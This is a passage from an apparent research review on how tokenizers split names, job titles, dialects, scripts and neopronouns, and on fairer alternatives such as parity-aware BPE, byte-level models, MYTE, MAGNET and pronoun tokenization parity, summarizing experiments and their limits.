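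The models gave these adjectives two to three percentage points more probability when the name was whole. In the medical descriptions, the fitting adjectives were ones like "worried" and "ill", so a higher probability did not always mean better treatment. The effect was strongest in Qwen and weak in Llama, and it reversed for loans in Ministral. By the last layer, it had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for jobs and medical descriptions, but it stayed positive for loans. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that splitting caused any of this, because they could not match the names by frequency in the training text.

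In another recent experiment, token count had no visible effect on models' final choices. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small open models choose which of two first names better fit a sentence, such as one about the next director of ten teams. Across 300,000 answers, the models generally favored women's names, older names, popular names and White names. The names they chose most often had about as many tokens as the average name. However, all the names came from lists of the 500 most popular in the United States, and such popular names probably vary little in token count.

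### Job titles in translation

The English word "physician" can refer to a man or a woman, but German has "Arzt" for a man and "Ärztin" for a woman. A translation program has to choose, and it is right more often for men. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, investigated whether this happens because the female forms take more tokens. (The first author's name also appears as Iluz.)

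The study tested translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, mainly with the open OpusMT models. Each test sentence names a job and contains a pronoun that shows the person's gender. Native speakers supplied male and female forms for 40 job titles, half for jobs held mostly by men and half for jobs held mostly by women. Some titles have several translations, so this gave 67 pairs of forms in German, 54 in Hebrew and 45 in Spanish.

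The female forms of these job titles took more tokens than the male forms, but the male forms also occurred almost ten times as often in the German text that Eluz and colleagues examined.

For every pair they computed two differences:

ΔS = F1(stereotypical form) − F1(other form)

ΔT = tokens(stereotypical form) − tokens(other form)

The fewer tokens the stereotypical form of a job title needed relative to the other form, the larger its advantage in accuracy. For "physician", which is classed as a typically male job, the stereotypical German form is "Arzt". Accuracy was measured by F1, a score that combines how often the model uses a form when it should with how often it is right when it does. The correlation between the difference in F1 and the difference in token count was −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew, all statistically significant. Comparing male and female forms instead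 gave weaker correlations, from −0.11 to −0.25, and none was significant.

Eluz and colleagues then counted how often each form appeared in a sample of about a million sentences of training text per language. More frequent forms had fewer tokens and higher accuracy. Once they took frequency into account, they found no significant link between number of tokens and accuracy in any of the three languages (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew). A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance when there is none, so values this high are consistent with splitting making no difference.

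These results could also occur if splitting made a small difference. With the 90 Spanish words in this study, a simple test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 and will usually miss one of 0.1. A non-significant result on 40 job titles does not prove that splitting has no effect.

Eluz and colleagues then changed the models in two ways. In one, they tuned only the embedding layer, using template sentences such as "She is the physician" with equal numbers of men and women. This took about ten minutes. In the other, they first gave every male and female form its own token, so that none were split, and then tuned the embeddings in the same way.

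| Language | Model | Male–female gap | Stereotype gap | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | original | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German | tuned | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German | new tokens, then tuned | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish | original | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish | tuned | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Spanish | new tokens, then tuned | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
| Hebrew | original | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
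| Hebrew | tuned | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew | new tokens, then tuned | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

Both gaps are in F1 points. Translation quality is the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

Tuning on balanced sentences reduced the male–female gap in all three languages, slightly reversing it in German. With the new tokens added, the German gap was closer to zero than with tuning alone, but the Spanish and Hebrew gaps were larger, and translation quality fell in every language.

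The accuracy gap between men and women can shrink while stereotyping increases. In German, tuning made the model about equally accurate for men and women, but the stereotype gap, which measures how much better the model does on people in typical jobs than on people in untypical ones, rose from 12.5 to 21.5.

This comparison somewhat favors the old tokens, which had gone through the model's full training, while the new ones were trained for only a few minutes on template sentences. A model that used the new tokens from the start might do better. But Eluz and colleagues cite earlier work in which translation systems that process text one character at a time had about as much gender bias in Czech and German as systems with ordinary tokens.

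### Words on either side of the cutoff

With names and job titles, researchers can never be sure they have fully controlled for frequency. Lesci and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing words just inside and just outside a vocabulary. If the vocabulary is limited to 32,000 tokens, the candidate token at rank 31,999 gets in and the one at rank 32,001 does not, though they are about equally frequent.

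This setting suits a method called regression discontinuity, which dates from 1960. A typical use compares students who narrowly won a scholarship with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be alike in everything except the scholarship, so if later success jumps at the cutoff, the scholarship is the likely cause.

Developers rarely publish the tokens that missed the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues therefore built their own tokenizer with 320,000 entries, cut it off at 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000, and trained small models with the shortened versions. For candidates in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, they fitted the equation

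Y = a + b · rank + ψ · W

Y is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the candidate's characters where they occur in a text. W is 1 if the candidate has its own token and 0 if the tokenizer splits it. The term b · rank accounts for any gradual change in probability as candidates get rarer, so ψ is the remaining jump at the cutoff, which is the causal effect of having a token.

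In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, Y was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside, a jump of 2.88 nats (natural-log units). In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. A WordPiece tokenizer gave nearly the same jump as BPE, and the estimate was stable as long as the window included at least 1,000 candidates on each side. The effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because words near that cutoff are frequent enough for the model to learn them well even in pieces.

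A perfect model would show no jump, because the true probability of a word does not depend on how a tokenizer splits it. The jump dropped sharply early in training but then grew again, and it was hardly smaller in a model with 850 million parameters than in one with 340 million. Nobody has measured the jump in today's leading models, which are far larger.

This is the strongest evidence that splitting words has an effect of its own, but it concerns English text in general. The experiment did not test names or job titles, and it measured how likely a model is to produce a word, which is different from how the model treats a person named in its input.

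For bias, the result matters most where a model has to choose between a whole word and a split one. If a translation model would find "Arzt" and "Ärztin" equally probable with a token for each, a 2.7-fold penalty for splitting "Ärztin" would lower its share from 50% to 27%. If the sentence made "Ärztin" ten times as probable as "Arzt", it would still be almost four times as probable after the same penalty. Splitting would then change the model's choice only when the two words are close in probability, and a study of 40 job titles could easily miss that effect.

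Splitting a word that the model merely reads usually matters less. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, a November 2026 study, cut single tokens in the input of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into two pieces and left everything else unchanged. The median split made the text that the model had to predict about 11% less probable, and more than a third of the splits made it more probable. A few splits lowered the probability far more. The worst, cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon, made the target text about 56 times less probable. However, OLMo had nearly always seen "river" as one token in training, whereas a model whose tokenizer splits a name will have seen that name split the same way throughout training.

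### Dialects, one character at a time

Dialects are a good test of splitting because two versions of a text can have the same meaning and use the same alphabet. Yang (2026) compared Standard American English with African American English and several other dialects in *The Dialect Tax*. Dialect spellings are rarer in training text, so tokenizers split some of them into more tokens. For example, "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" takes three.

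The average difference in token counts between dialects is small. Across seven tokenizers, tweets in African American English took 0.07 more tokens per word than the same tweets in the standard dialect, or about one extra token every 14 words. In a second collection, Appalachian, African American and Chicano English took more tokens than Standard American English, and Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. The dialects ranked in the same order for tokenizers released up to seven years apart.

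Singaporean English took the fewest tokens of the five dialects but was the hardest for the models. The median model's perplexity, the inverse of the average probability it gave each token, was 4.9 times as high on the Singaporean texts as on the standard version. Appalachian English took the most tokens, and its ratio was only 2.1. A program generated these texts with grammatical rules, so they are only a rough guide to how people write, but they show that a text can take few tokens and still be unfamiliar to a model.

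The unfamiliarity affects how well models solve problems. Yang gave language models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each in both Standard American and African American English. Every model did worse in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 could write out its reasoning, it scored 91.1% in Standard American English and 88.0% in African American English.

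To test whether splitting causes this gap, Yang fed the problems to nine open models one character at a time. The models' vocabularies include single characters as tokens, so they can read this input without changes to their parameters. "Building" and "buildin'" then take eight tokens each. The gap should close if it came from how the tokenizer splits dialect words in the input.

Splitting the text into characters instead of ordinary tokens did not significantly change the accuracy gap between dialects overall. The gap widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in four. A simple classifier could still identify a problem's dialect from a model's hidden states, with at least 99% accuracy for ordinary tokens and at least 86% for characters.

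Yang's introduction states that character input narrows the gap between dialects in the model's uncertainty about each next token as it processes the problem, but the results section states that it does not. The published numbers fit the results section better. African American English caused more uncertainty than the standard dialect in 93% of pairs, both with ordinary tokens and with characters, and switching to characters widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

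Random typing errors are another argument against splitting as the main cause. Yang also tested the models on standard English with letters deleted, inserted or replaced, with odd capitals, and in translation. None of these changes lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for African American English. Typing errors almost certainly break words into more tokens than dialect spellings do, so if splitting were the main problem, they should lower accuracy more.

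Yang swapped tokenizers only at inference, after all nine models had already learned English from ordinary tokens. If a model learns less from "buildin'" in three pieces than it would from a single token, its parameters already reflect that loss, and character input can't undo it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much splitting words matters during training.

Three further measurements suggest that the models' difficulties with African American English extend well beyond the tokenizer. First, Yang examined versions of the nine models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. On average, these versions gave each token of the dialect a probability lower by a factor of about 1.75 (0.56 nats).

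Yang also computed the gradient for each problem, which is the direction in which training on that text would change the model's parameters. The gradients were less similar for the same problem written in two dialects (cosine similarity 0.35) than for two unrelated problems in the standard dialect (0.57). Deleting 15% of the letters in a standard text had about the same effect on the gradient as translating it into the dialect.

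Finally, Yang tested ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during later tuning. Eight of them scored one dialect higher overall, but the difference was small and depended on the subject. On average, they gave higher scores to Standard American English in programming problems and to African American English in planning problems. Scores this inconsistent are unlikely to correct a gap that the language model already has.

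### How much of a gap splitting can explain

Splitting can affect a model's predictions and still explain little of the dialect gap, because tokenizers split the two dialects almost equally. The two studies together allow a rough estimate. If losing its own token lowers a word's log-probability by 1 nat, as in the larger models that Lesci and colleagues trained, then 0.07 extra tokens per word would lower it by about 0.07 nats per word on average. Yang found a gap of 0.56 nats per token, and a word has slightly more than one token, so splitting would account for about a tenth of the gap. The studies used different texts and models, so this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even then most of the gap would have another source. The most likely source is that models are trained on much less text in African American English, though Yang did not test this.

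The same calculation gives a different result for languages that tokenizers split heavily. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yorùbá takes about one more token per word than English, roughly 15 times the difference between the two dialects. If each split lowers quality, the total gap for such languages could be substantial. That would fit Rust and colleagues' finding that, in an older generation of models, a language's tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of training text in that language. Evidence that splitting matters little for English dialects is therefore a weak reason to stop improving tokenizers for Yorùbá or Amharic.

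Tokenizers also split names and job titles very unequally, but much of the unequal treatment by models remains when token counts are equal. If a developer gave "Nichelle" its own token, a model would probably become more likely to write the name. This would not remove the model's association between "Nichelle" and "violent", because Black and White women's names were separable even when each name was a single token. For "Ärztin", balanced training sentences helped more than adding a token for the word.

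None of these experiments measured how much a group loses when a tokenizer splits its words throughout training. Measuring that requires training models on the same text with different tokenizers, such as ordinary BPE and the parity-aware version.

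## Models trained with fairer tokenizers or on bytes

The most direct way to measure a fairer tokenizer's effect on a model is to train two models on the same text, one with the fairer tokenizer and one with an ordinary one. Such experiments are expensive, so there are few of them, and most use small models. They usually check whether token counts become more equal between languages and whether the model still answers questions as well as before. Some researchers instead train the model on bytes, without a tokenizer. Hardly any of this work tests for social bias.

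### Giving each merge to the worst-compressed language

Classical BPE looks for a list of merges m that compresses the whole corpus as much as possible:

maximize CR(corpus; m)

CR is the compression rate, which is the amount of text divided by the number of tokens. The developer fixes the number of merges in advance. In a corpus that is mostly English, the quickest way to raise this rate is usually to shorten the English text. Foroutan and colleagues gave their parity-aware BPE a different goal:

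maximize the minimum over all languages l of CR(l; m)

A list of merges is now only as good as its result for the language it compresses worst. Like classical BPE, the algorithm approaches its goal one merge at a time. For each merge it does the following:

1. It tokenizes a small set of parallel sentences with the merges made so far and finds the language that needs the most tokens.
2. It counts adjacent pairs in that language's part of the training corpus only.
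3. It joins the most frequent of these pairs, and applies the merge to the text of every language.

Suppose the training corpus contains the English words "see" (nine times) and "sea" (three times) and the Swahili words "ninaona" ("I see", twice) and "anaona" ("he or she sees", once). Every word starts out split into single letters, and the only parallel sentence is "I see" with its translation "ninaona".

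Classical BPE joins s + e because it is the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, occurring 12 times. Parity-aware BPE first compares token counts for the parallel sentence, which takes four tokens in English and seven in Swahili. Because Swahili takes more, the algorithm counts only Swahili pairs. It joins the most frequent one, n + a, which occurs twice in each of the three Swahili words, or six times in all.

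| | Pair joined | Tokens in "I see" | Tokens in "ninaona" | Premium of Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merge | | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Classical BPE | s + e | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Parity-aware BPE | n + a | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

The Swahili text is still five tokens long and the English four, so parity-aware BPE chooses its next merge from the Swahili text too. Classical BPE merges n + a only at its third step, after it has made "see" a single token.

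The parallel sentences are used only to choose which language gets the next merge, so a developer doesn't need many. Foroutan and colleagues used 997 from FLORES+, a newer version of the FLORES translations, and got most of the benefit with 100. The much larger training corpus needs no translations, only a label for the language of each text. Once the vocabulary is finished, the tokenizer splits new text the same way as any other BPE tokenizer.

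Strict parity can waste merges. A language that barely benefits from further merges, for instance because most of its words are already single tokens, may stay in last place and so take every merge. One variant of the algorithm prevents this by capping the number of merges each language can take within a moving window. In the experiments with 30 languages, the cap was about 7 of the last 100 merges.

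A hybrid variant makes the first half of the merges in the classical way and the second half by the parity rule, which lets a developer trade some equality for overall compression. Developers without parallel text can use the ratio variant, in which they set a target compression rate for each language and the next merge goes to the language furthest below its target.

### How equal the token counts became

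Foroutan and colleagues built tokenizers with 128,000 entries for 30 languages from two collections of web text, FineWeb2 and mC4. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means full equality.

| Tokenizer | Gini, built from FineWeb2 | Gini, built from mC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical BPE | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Parity-aware | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Parity-aware, window | 0.009 | 0.029 |
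| Parity-aware, hybrid | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| Parity-aware, hybrid and window | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Parity-aware, ratio | 0.040 | |

With FineWeb2, the basic version removed 89% of the inequality. The average sentence took about 36 tokens with either tokenizer, so the algorithm mostly moved tokens from some languages to others. Speakers of the languages that classical BPE compresses best would need slightly more tokens than before.

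The 0.007 is probably close to the best case, because the sentences used to guide the merges and those used to measure the result, though different, both came from FLORES+. The counts may be less equal on legal documents or text messages.

More languages also make parity harder to reach. With 60 languages and mC4, the Gini coefficient fell only from 0.144 to 0.083, and the average sentence took about 5% more tokens. The test sentences used 59% of the vocabulary, compared with 73% for classical BPE, which suggests that the algorithm used many merges on languages that could no longer benefit. The window variant raised vocabulary use to 70%, but its Gini coefficient was higher, at 0.101.

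A simpler remedy, giving every language the same number of documents in the tokenizer's training corpus, helped much less. In the 30-language experiment with mC4, it lowered classical BPE's coefficient from 0.067 to 0.051.

### What happened to the models

To see whether equal token counts affect a model's answers, Foroutan and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb2. One used a classical tokenizer, one the hybrid variant, and one the hybrid variant with a window. All three tokenizers were trained on mC4, so their Gini coefficients were 0.067 for the classical tokenizer and 0.027 and 0.031 for the two hybrids. They report no results for a model trained with the tokenizer that scored 0.007.

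The models were evaluated on 12 multiple-choice tests of reading comprehension, common sense, paraphrases and exam knowledge, which together covered 22 languages. The hybrid model did better than the classical model in 14 languages, worse in 6 and equally well in 2. The average gain was about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the differences were smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

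| Language | Guessing | Classical BPE | Hybrid | Standard error (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.5% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 1.8 |
| German | 30.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% | 3.4 |
| Persian | 25.0% | 42.8% | 39.2% | 5.3 |
| Tamil | 31.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% | 2.9 |
| Bengali | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 3.0 |

Foroutan and colleagues treat these tests as a check that the fairer tokenizers do no harm, and the results are reassuring on that point. But the results are weak evidence that the tokenizers don't help. In Bengali and Tamil, which ordinary tokenizers tend to split into many tokens, the classical model did no better than guessing, and a better tokenizer can hardly raise a score if the model can't do the task.

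Foroutan and colleagues also found evidence of a benefit using a more sensitive measure, how well each model predicts ordinary text, calculated per byte so that token counts don't distort the comparison. With the classical tokenizer, predictions were much worse in a handful of languages than in the rest. The parity-aware tokenizers largely removed these outliers, while the average stayed about the same. This suggests a smaller quality gap between languages, though nobody has shown that it carries over to useful tasks.

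None of the 12 tests measures stereotyping. There is little reason to expect stereotyping to change, because all three models learned from the same text, with the same associations between jobs and genders.

Evidence is mixed on whether token counts predict model quality in general. Clara Meister, who led the parity work with Foroutan, wrote a program that computes many tokenizer measures, including the Gini coefficient. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models that differed only in their tokenizers. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary was a good predictor of how well the model predicted text, with correlations of up to 0.80. Accuracy on tasks depended more on details such as how the tokenizer split numbers and line breaks.

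Meister also cites conflicting earlier studies. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* found that parity did not reliably predict performance, while a 2025 study of dialects found that it did. For now, the best-supported reason to equalize token counts is that people pay by the token.

Parity-aware BPE is available through Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, so developers can try it easily. Foroutan and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on models much larger than 3 billion parameters is still unknown.

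### Why equal data does not give equal counts

Balancing the corpus did little in these experiments. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, by Catherine Arnett and three colleagues, helps to explain why. It describes single-language tokenizers, each trained on 300 megabytes of text in its own language. Their token counts also differed widely, even though the languages did not have to share a vocabulary.

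Arnett's team first looked for properties that correlated with high counts. The best predictor was a mismatch between the text a tokenizer learned from and the text it was tested on. The share of spaces in a language's text and the length of the tokens used in the test text also helped predict the counts. Together, these three properties explained only about 30% of the variation.

The team then changed each factor in turn. To remove the mismatch in content, they used translated text to rebuild the tokenizers for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Khmer, Burmese and Japanese. The counts changed by only about 1%, so the mismatch was probably not an important cause, even though it was the best predictor.

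Making every vocabulary larger lowered the token counts for all languages but left the differences between them about as large as before. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language worked much better. For each language, the team fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size and used it to estimate how many entries the vocabulary would need to encode the FLORES sentences in 56,000 tokens. Tokenizers of these sizes had only about 15% of the variance between languages that equal-sized tokenizers had. A developer building a multilingual vocabulary by joining single-language ones, as Petrov and colleagues proposed, should therefore not give every language the same number of entries.

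The other successful change was to let tokens contain spaces. Partway through building its vocabulary, SuperBPE, a newer method, stops splitting text at spaces, so it can learn "of the" as one token. It lowered the average token count and the differences between languages at every vocabulary size the team tried. Parity-aware BPE normally keeps splitting text at spaces, so it can't encode a language in fewer than one token per word. Foroutan and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

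Some splitting rules do even more damage. Arnett's team cite research on Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala which found that common rules split off vowel signs as if they were punctuation. The tokenizer cannot merge text across these splits, so more training data cannot fix the problem.

The team trained no language models, so their results cover only how many tokens a text takes. They also worry that tokens can become too long. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so longer tokens leave it less computation to predict the same text.

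### Bytes are not neutral

A model that reads bytes doesn't need a vocabulary built from a corpus, so languages don't have to share a limited number of vocabulary entries. In a 2022 paper cited by Foroutan and colleagues, Ada Wan argued that representing text as characters or bytes is inherently fair.

Scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character. In UTF-8, a Telugu letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. *MAGNET* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna." The English sentence takes 43 bytes and its Telugu translation takes 148, though both have seven words. A model that processes every byte separately needs about 3.4 times as many steps for the Telugu sentence.

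Whether this shows up in a fairness score depends on the unit. A byte model uses exactly one token per byte in both languages, so if a researcher divides token counts by bytes, the Gini coefficient is 0. With tokens per sentence, the same two counts give

G = 2 × (148 − 43) / (2 × 4 × 95.5) ≈ 0.27

where 95.5 is the average of 43 and 148. Meister therefore recommends counting per line of a parallel text.

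Using bytes reduces the most extreme premiums. Shan's premium drops from 15 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 3.94 in bytes, a figure that Arnett's team take from Petrov and colleagues. But the premium falls almost entirely because English text needs about five times as many tokens as before. The Shan count hardly changes, since a tokenizer that falls back on single bytes already handles Shan byte by byte.

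Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that using bytes moves tokenizer design elsewhere but doesn't remove it. This describes recent byte-based methods well, since each still groups bytes into larger units and somebody must decide how to group them.

### Shorter codes for meaningful word parts

One option is to replace UTF-8 with a fairer code. In *MYTE*, Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues (2024) kept the 256 byte values but changed what some of them mean. They assigned short byte sequences to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "walk" and "-ing". They chose morphemes because a sentence and its translation should have about the same number of them, whatever the script.

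MYTE's morphemes come from a program called Morfessor, which picked out 4,096 in each of 99 languages, so a small language got as many as English. To make room for their codes, MYTE writes a capital letter as a marker followed by the small letter. This frees the 26 byte values that UTF-8 uses for A to Z. One becomes the marker, and the others start the morpheme codes. Within each group of scripts, the 64 highest-ranked morphemes get two-byte codes, the next 4,096 get three bytes and the rest get four. A four-letter Telugu morpheme therefore takes at most four bytes, compared with 12 in UTF-8.

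Limisiewicz and colleagues measured parity on the FLORES sentences. The highest premium over English fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Text became shorter in all 99 languages, by almost 70% in Burmese but only 1% in Vietnamese and Chinese. In languages with little data and a non-Latin script, the average sentence shrank from 305 bytes to 145.

Languages that the designers leave out can end up relatively worse off. Santali, a language of India, is written in Ol Chiki, a script that none of the 99 languages uses. Its sentences took 365 bytes both before and after the change, while English sentences became shorter, so Santali's premium over English rose from 2.80 to 3.35. MYTE has unused codes, so a later version could include more scripts.

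Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models called MyT5 on the new code and compared them with Google's byte-based ByT5 models, which they retrained for the same number of steps. MyT5 predicted text better in every language, most clearly in those whose text the new code had made much shorter. The size of the improvement is hard to trust because the largest ByT5 model predicted text worse than the smallest, which suggests a problem in its training.

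Results on practical tasks in languages with little data were mixed:

| Task | ByT5 | MyT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| Finding names in text | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Turning requests into commands | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Translating from English | 20.1 | 20.4 |

Higher scores are better on every task, but the tasks use different scales. MyT5 was faster on all four tasks, by about 20% in translation. Parity clearly reduced the compute gap here, but it did not make the model better overall.

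### A separate splitter for each script

MAGNET, which shares three authors with MYTE, leaves the bytes as they are and lets the model learn where to divide them. A few small layers first read the text byte by byte. A boundary predictor then estimates the probability that a segment ends at each byte. The model averages the vectors in each segment, passes the averages through its ten main layers, and turns the results back into predictions for single bytes.

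Without further guidance, the predictor might put a boundary after every byte. Training therefore includes a penalty that depends on the number of segments k in a text of N bytes:

penalty = −log [ C(N, k) βᵏ (1 − β)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ]

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N positions. The penalty is smallest when k is close to βN, so the developer controls the average segment length through β. With β = 0.2, segments average about five bytes.

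An earlier method used one predictor and one β for all languages, and so it kept the inequality of UTF-8. Ahia and colleagues gave each group of scripts its own predictor and set β to 1 divided by the average number of bytes per word. That is about 5 bytes for English, 10 for Russian and 20 for Telugu. For the sentence about the wrestlers, the two approaches should give roughly these numbers of segments:

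| | English (43 bytes) | Telugu (148 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Same β for all scripts | 9 | 30 |
| Separate β for each script | 9 | 7 |

Ahia and colleagues trained models with about 126 million parameters on nine languages in Latin, Cyrillic and Indian scripts, and measured parity on FLORES. Of the methods they compared, MAGNET gave the most equal segment counts across languages. For the Indian languages, it produced nearly five times fewer segments than BPE tokenizers built from the same text, even though those tokenizers had up to 250,000 entries and were built with extra weight on smaller languages.

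Stronger compression lowered accuracy in the languages it was supposed to help. Average performance in the Indian languages fell by about 5%, while those written in Latin or Cyrillic script lost little or nothing. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in Telugu was 67.2% with plain bytes, 66.5% with mild compression and 64.7% with strong compression.

Equal counts are also possible without this loss. In its mildest setting, MAGNET makes segments about one character long in every script, and its average accuracy was as good as with plain bytes. But English text is then as long as it is in bytes, and text in every language takes many more steps to process than with an ordinary tokenizer. The results are consistent with the concern of Arnett's team that a model may do worse when each unit covers too much text, though these models are very small and larger ones could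 behave differently.

MAGNET also relies on spaces to count words, which makes β harder to set for Chinese, Japanese or Thai. Languages that share a predictor can still differ, because only one language per group determines β.

### Byte Latent Transformer

In the largest of these byte-based experiments, *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) trained models with 8 billion parameters at Meta and compared them with one that used the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's open model. They wanted a byte model that could match an ordinary one using the same amount of computation, and were not aiming at fairness between languages.

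Their method groups bytes into patches according to how hard the text is to predict. A small language model reads the bytes first and computes the entropy of its prediction for each next byte,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where v runs over the 256 byte values. H is 0 when the small model is certain and grows with its uncertainty. A new patch starts wherever H rises above a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and forms a patch of its own. The "e" is hard too, but the rest of the name is then easy, so one patch covers everything from the "e" to the end. The large model runs once per patch, which concentrates its effort on the uncertain places.

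The byte model scored an average of 61.1 on seven mainly English tests, compared with 60.0 for the model with Llama 3's tokenizer. Pagnoni and colleagues also tested translation between English and 27 other languages. The byte model was better at translating into English from 24 of them, and some of the largest gains were for languages written in scripts that tokenizers usually split into many tokens.

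| Language | Into English, tokenizer | Into English, bytes | From English, tokenizer | From English, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Vietnamese | 31.2 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| Average of 27 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

These BLEU scores are some of the best evidence that dropping the tokenizer can narrow a quality gap, because both models had the same training data. But the gap is still enormous. Amharic scores 3.1 out of 100, which means the translations are close to useless. Translation into Vietnamese and Thai got clearly worse.

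Pagnoni and colleagues do not report how many patches each language needs, so their results don't show whether the method reduces the cost gap. Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody has studied parity for models of this type.

Patching could narrow or widen the gap between languages. The extra bytes in scripts like Telugu are easy to predict, since the first byte of every Telugu letter is the same and the second has only two possible values. They should rarely start a new patch, which would remove much of the disadvantage of UTF-8. But the small model learns from the same data as the large one, so it will be more uncertain in languages with little text, which means more patches and more computation. Counting the patches for the FLORES sentences would show which effect is larger, and would take little computation.

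A simpler version of the model shows how a rule about bytes can favor English. It starts a new patch after every "space-like" byte, which is meant to give one patch per word. Every byte counts as space-like unless it is a Latin letter, a digit or a later byte of a multi-byte character, so the first byte of each Telugu letter counts. The English sentence about the wrestlers therefore has seven patches and the Telugu one has about 47, a premium of nearly 7, which is twice the premium with plain bytes.

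### Gender in speech translation

All of these methods compare languages, and none of the experiments tested how the models treat women and men. A rare direct test comes from speech translation. In *How to Split*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021) trained systems to translate spoken English into written Italian and French, using five ways of splitting the written translation, including BPE and single characters.

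English often leaves gender open where Italian and French have to mark it. "I am tired" becomes "sono stanca" if the speaker is a woman and "sono stanco" if he is a man. Gaido and colleagues found that systems using BPE translated well overall but showed more gender bias, while systems that wrote one character at a time were better at getting gender right. They then proposed a combined system to keep the overall quality of BPE and the character-level systems' better handling of gender.

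Because the experiment changed the splitting before training, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between token counts and errors. Its results conflict with some research on written text. Iluz and colleagues studied job titles and found no significant link between token count and accuracy after accounting for frequency, and the character-based systems they cite were about as biased as ordinary ones. Differences in the languages or the type of input could explain the disagreement. Together, the results suggest that splitting can affect gender in translation but does not always do so.

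Female job titles are rarer than male ones and often have an extra ending, as in German "Ärztin" (female "doctor"). The extra ending is one reason Iluz and colleagues expected them to take more tokens. The difference in token counts was smaller in Spanish, which often just changes the last letter, as in "consejero" and "consejera" (male and female "adviser").

Parity-aware BPE would probably not help with this. It determines which language gets the next merge, but within that language it still joins the most frequent pair. If "consejero" is more common than "consejera", the masculine form will usually become a single token first, even if the tokenizer compresses Spanish and English equally well. The same applies to any rare word in a well-served language, including the newer English pronouns.

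## Giving rare pronouns their own tokens

Some people, many of them nonbinary, use newer pronouns called neopronouns, such as "xe" or "ze", instead of "he", "she" or "they". Neopronouns change form as other English pronouns do. "Xe" becomes "xem" as an object, "xyr" or "xyrs" for possession, and "xemself" as a reflexive. If a user tells a language model that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem and the model then calls Aamari "he", it has misgendered Aamari. A model has a quality gap if it misgenders people who use "xe" more often than people who use "she".

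In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) traced part of this gap to BPE. BPE keeps "her" whole because it is common in English text, but splits the neopronoun form "xir" into pieces such as "x" and "ir". The forms of "he" and "she" have a fertility, or average number of tokens per word, of 1.20, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns such as "xe". For example, five forms have a fertility of 1.20 when four are single tokens and one, such as "himself", takes two.

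A split pronoun is a particular problem when the model has to write it. If the tokenizer cuts "xem" into "x" and "em", then

P(xem) = P(x) × P(em | x)

and the model has to put an "x" where a pronoun belongs. It has mostly seen that letter in equations and in words like "x-ray", so it has little reason to do so.

### The repair

Ovalle and colleagues call their remedy pronoun tokenization parity. It repairs an existing model, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one:

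1. Add every form of the pronoun (xe, xem, xyr, xyrs, xemself) to the vocabulary as a single token.
2. Give each new token its own vector, which starts out random.
3. Tune the model on biographies in which a program has replaced some of the pronouns with the new ones.

The third step is a form of counterfactual data augmentation. "She published her first novel in 1998" becomes "Xe published xyr first novel in 1998". The replacement has to match the pronoun's grammatical role, since "her" becomes "xyr" in "her novel" but "xem" in "I called her".

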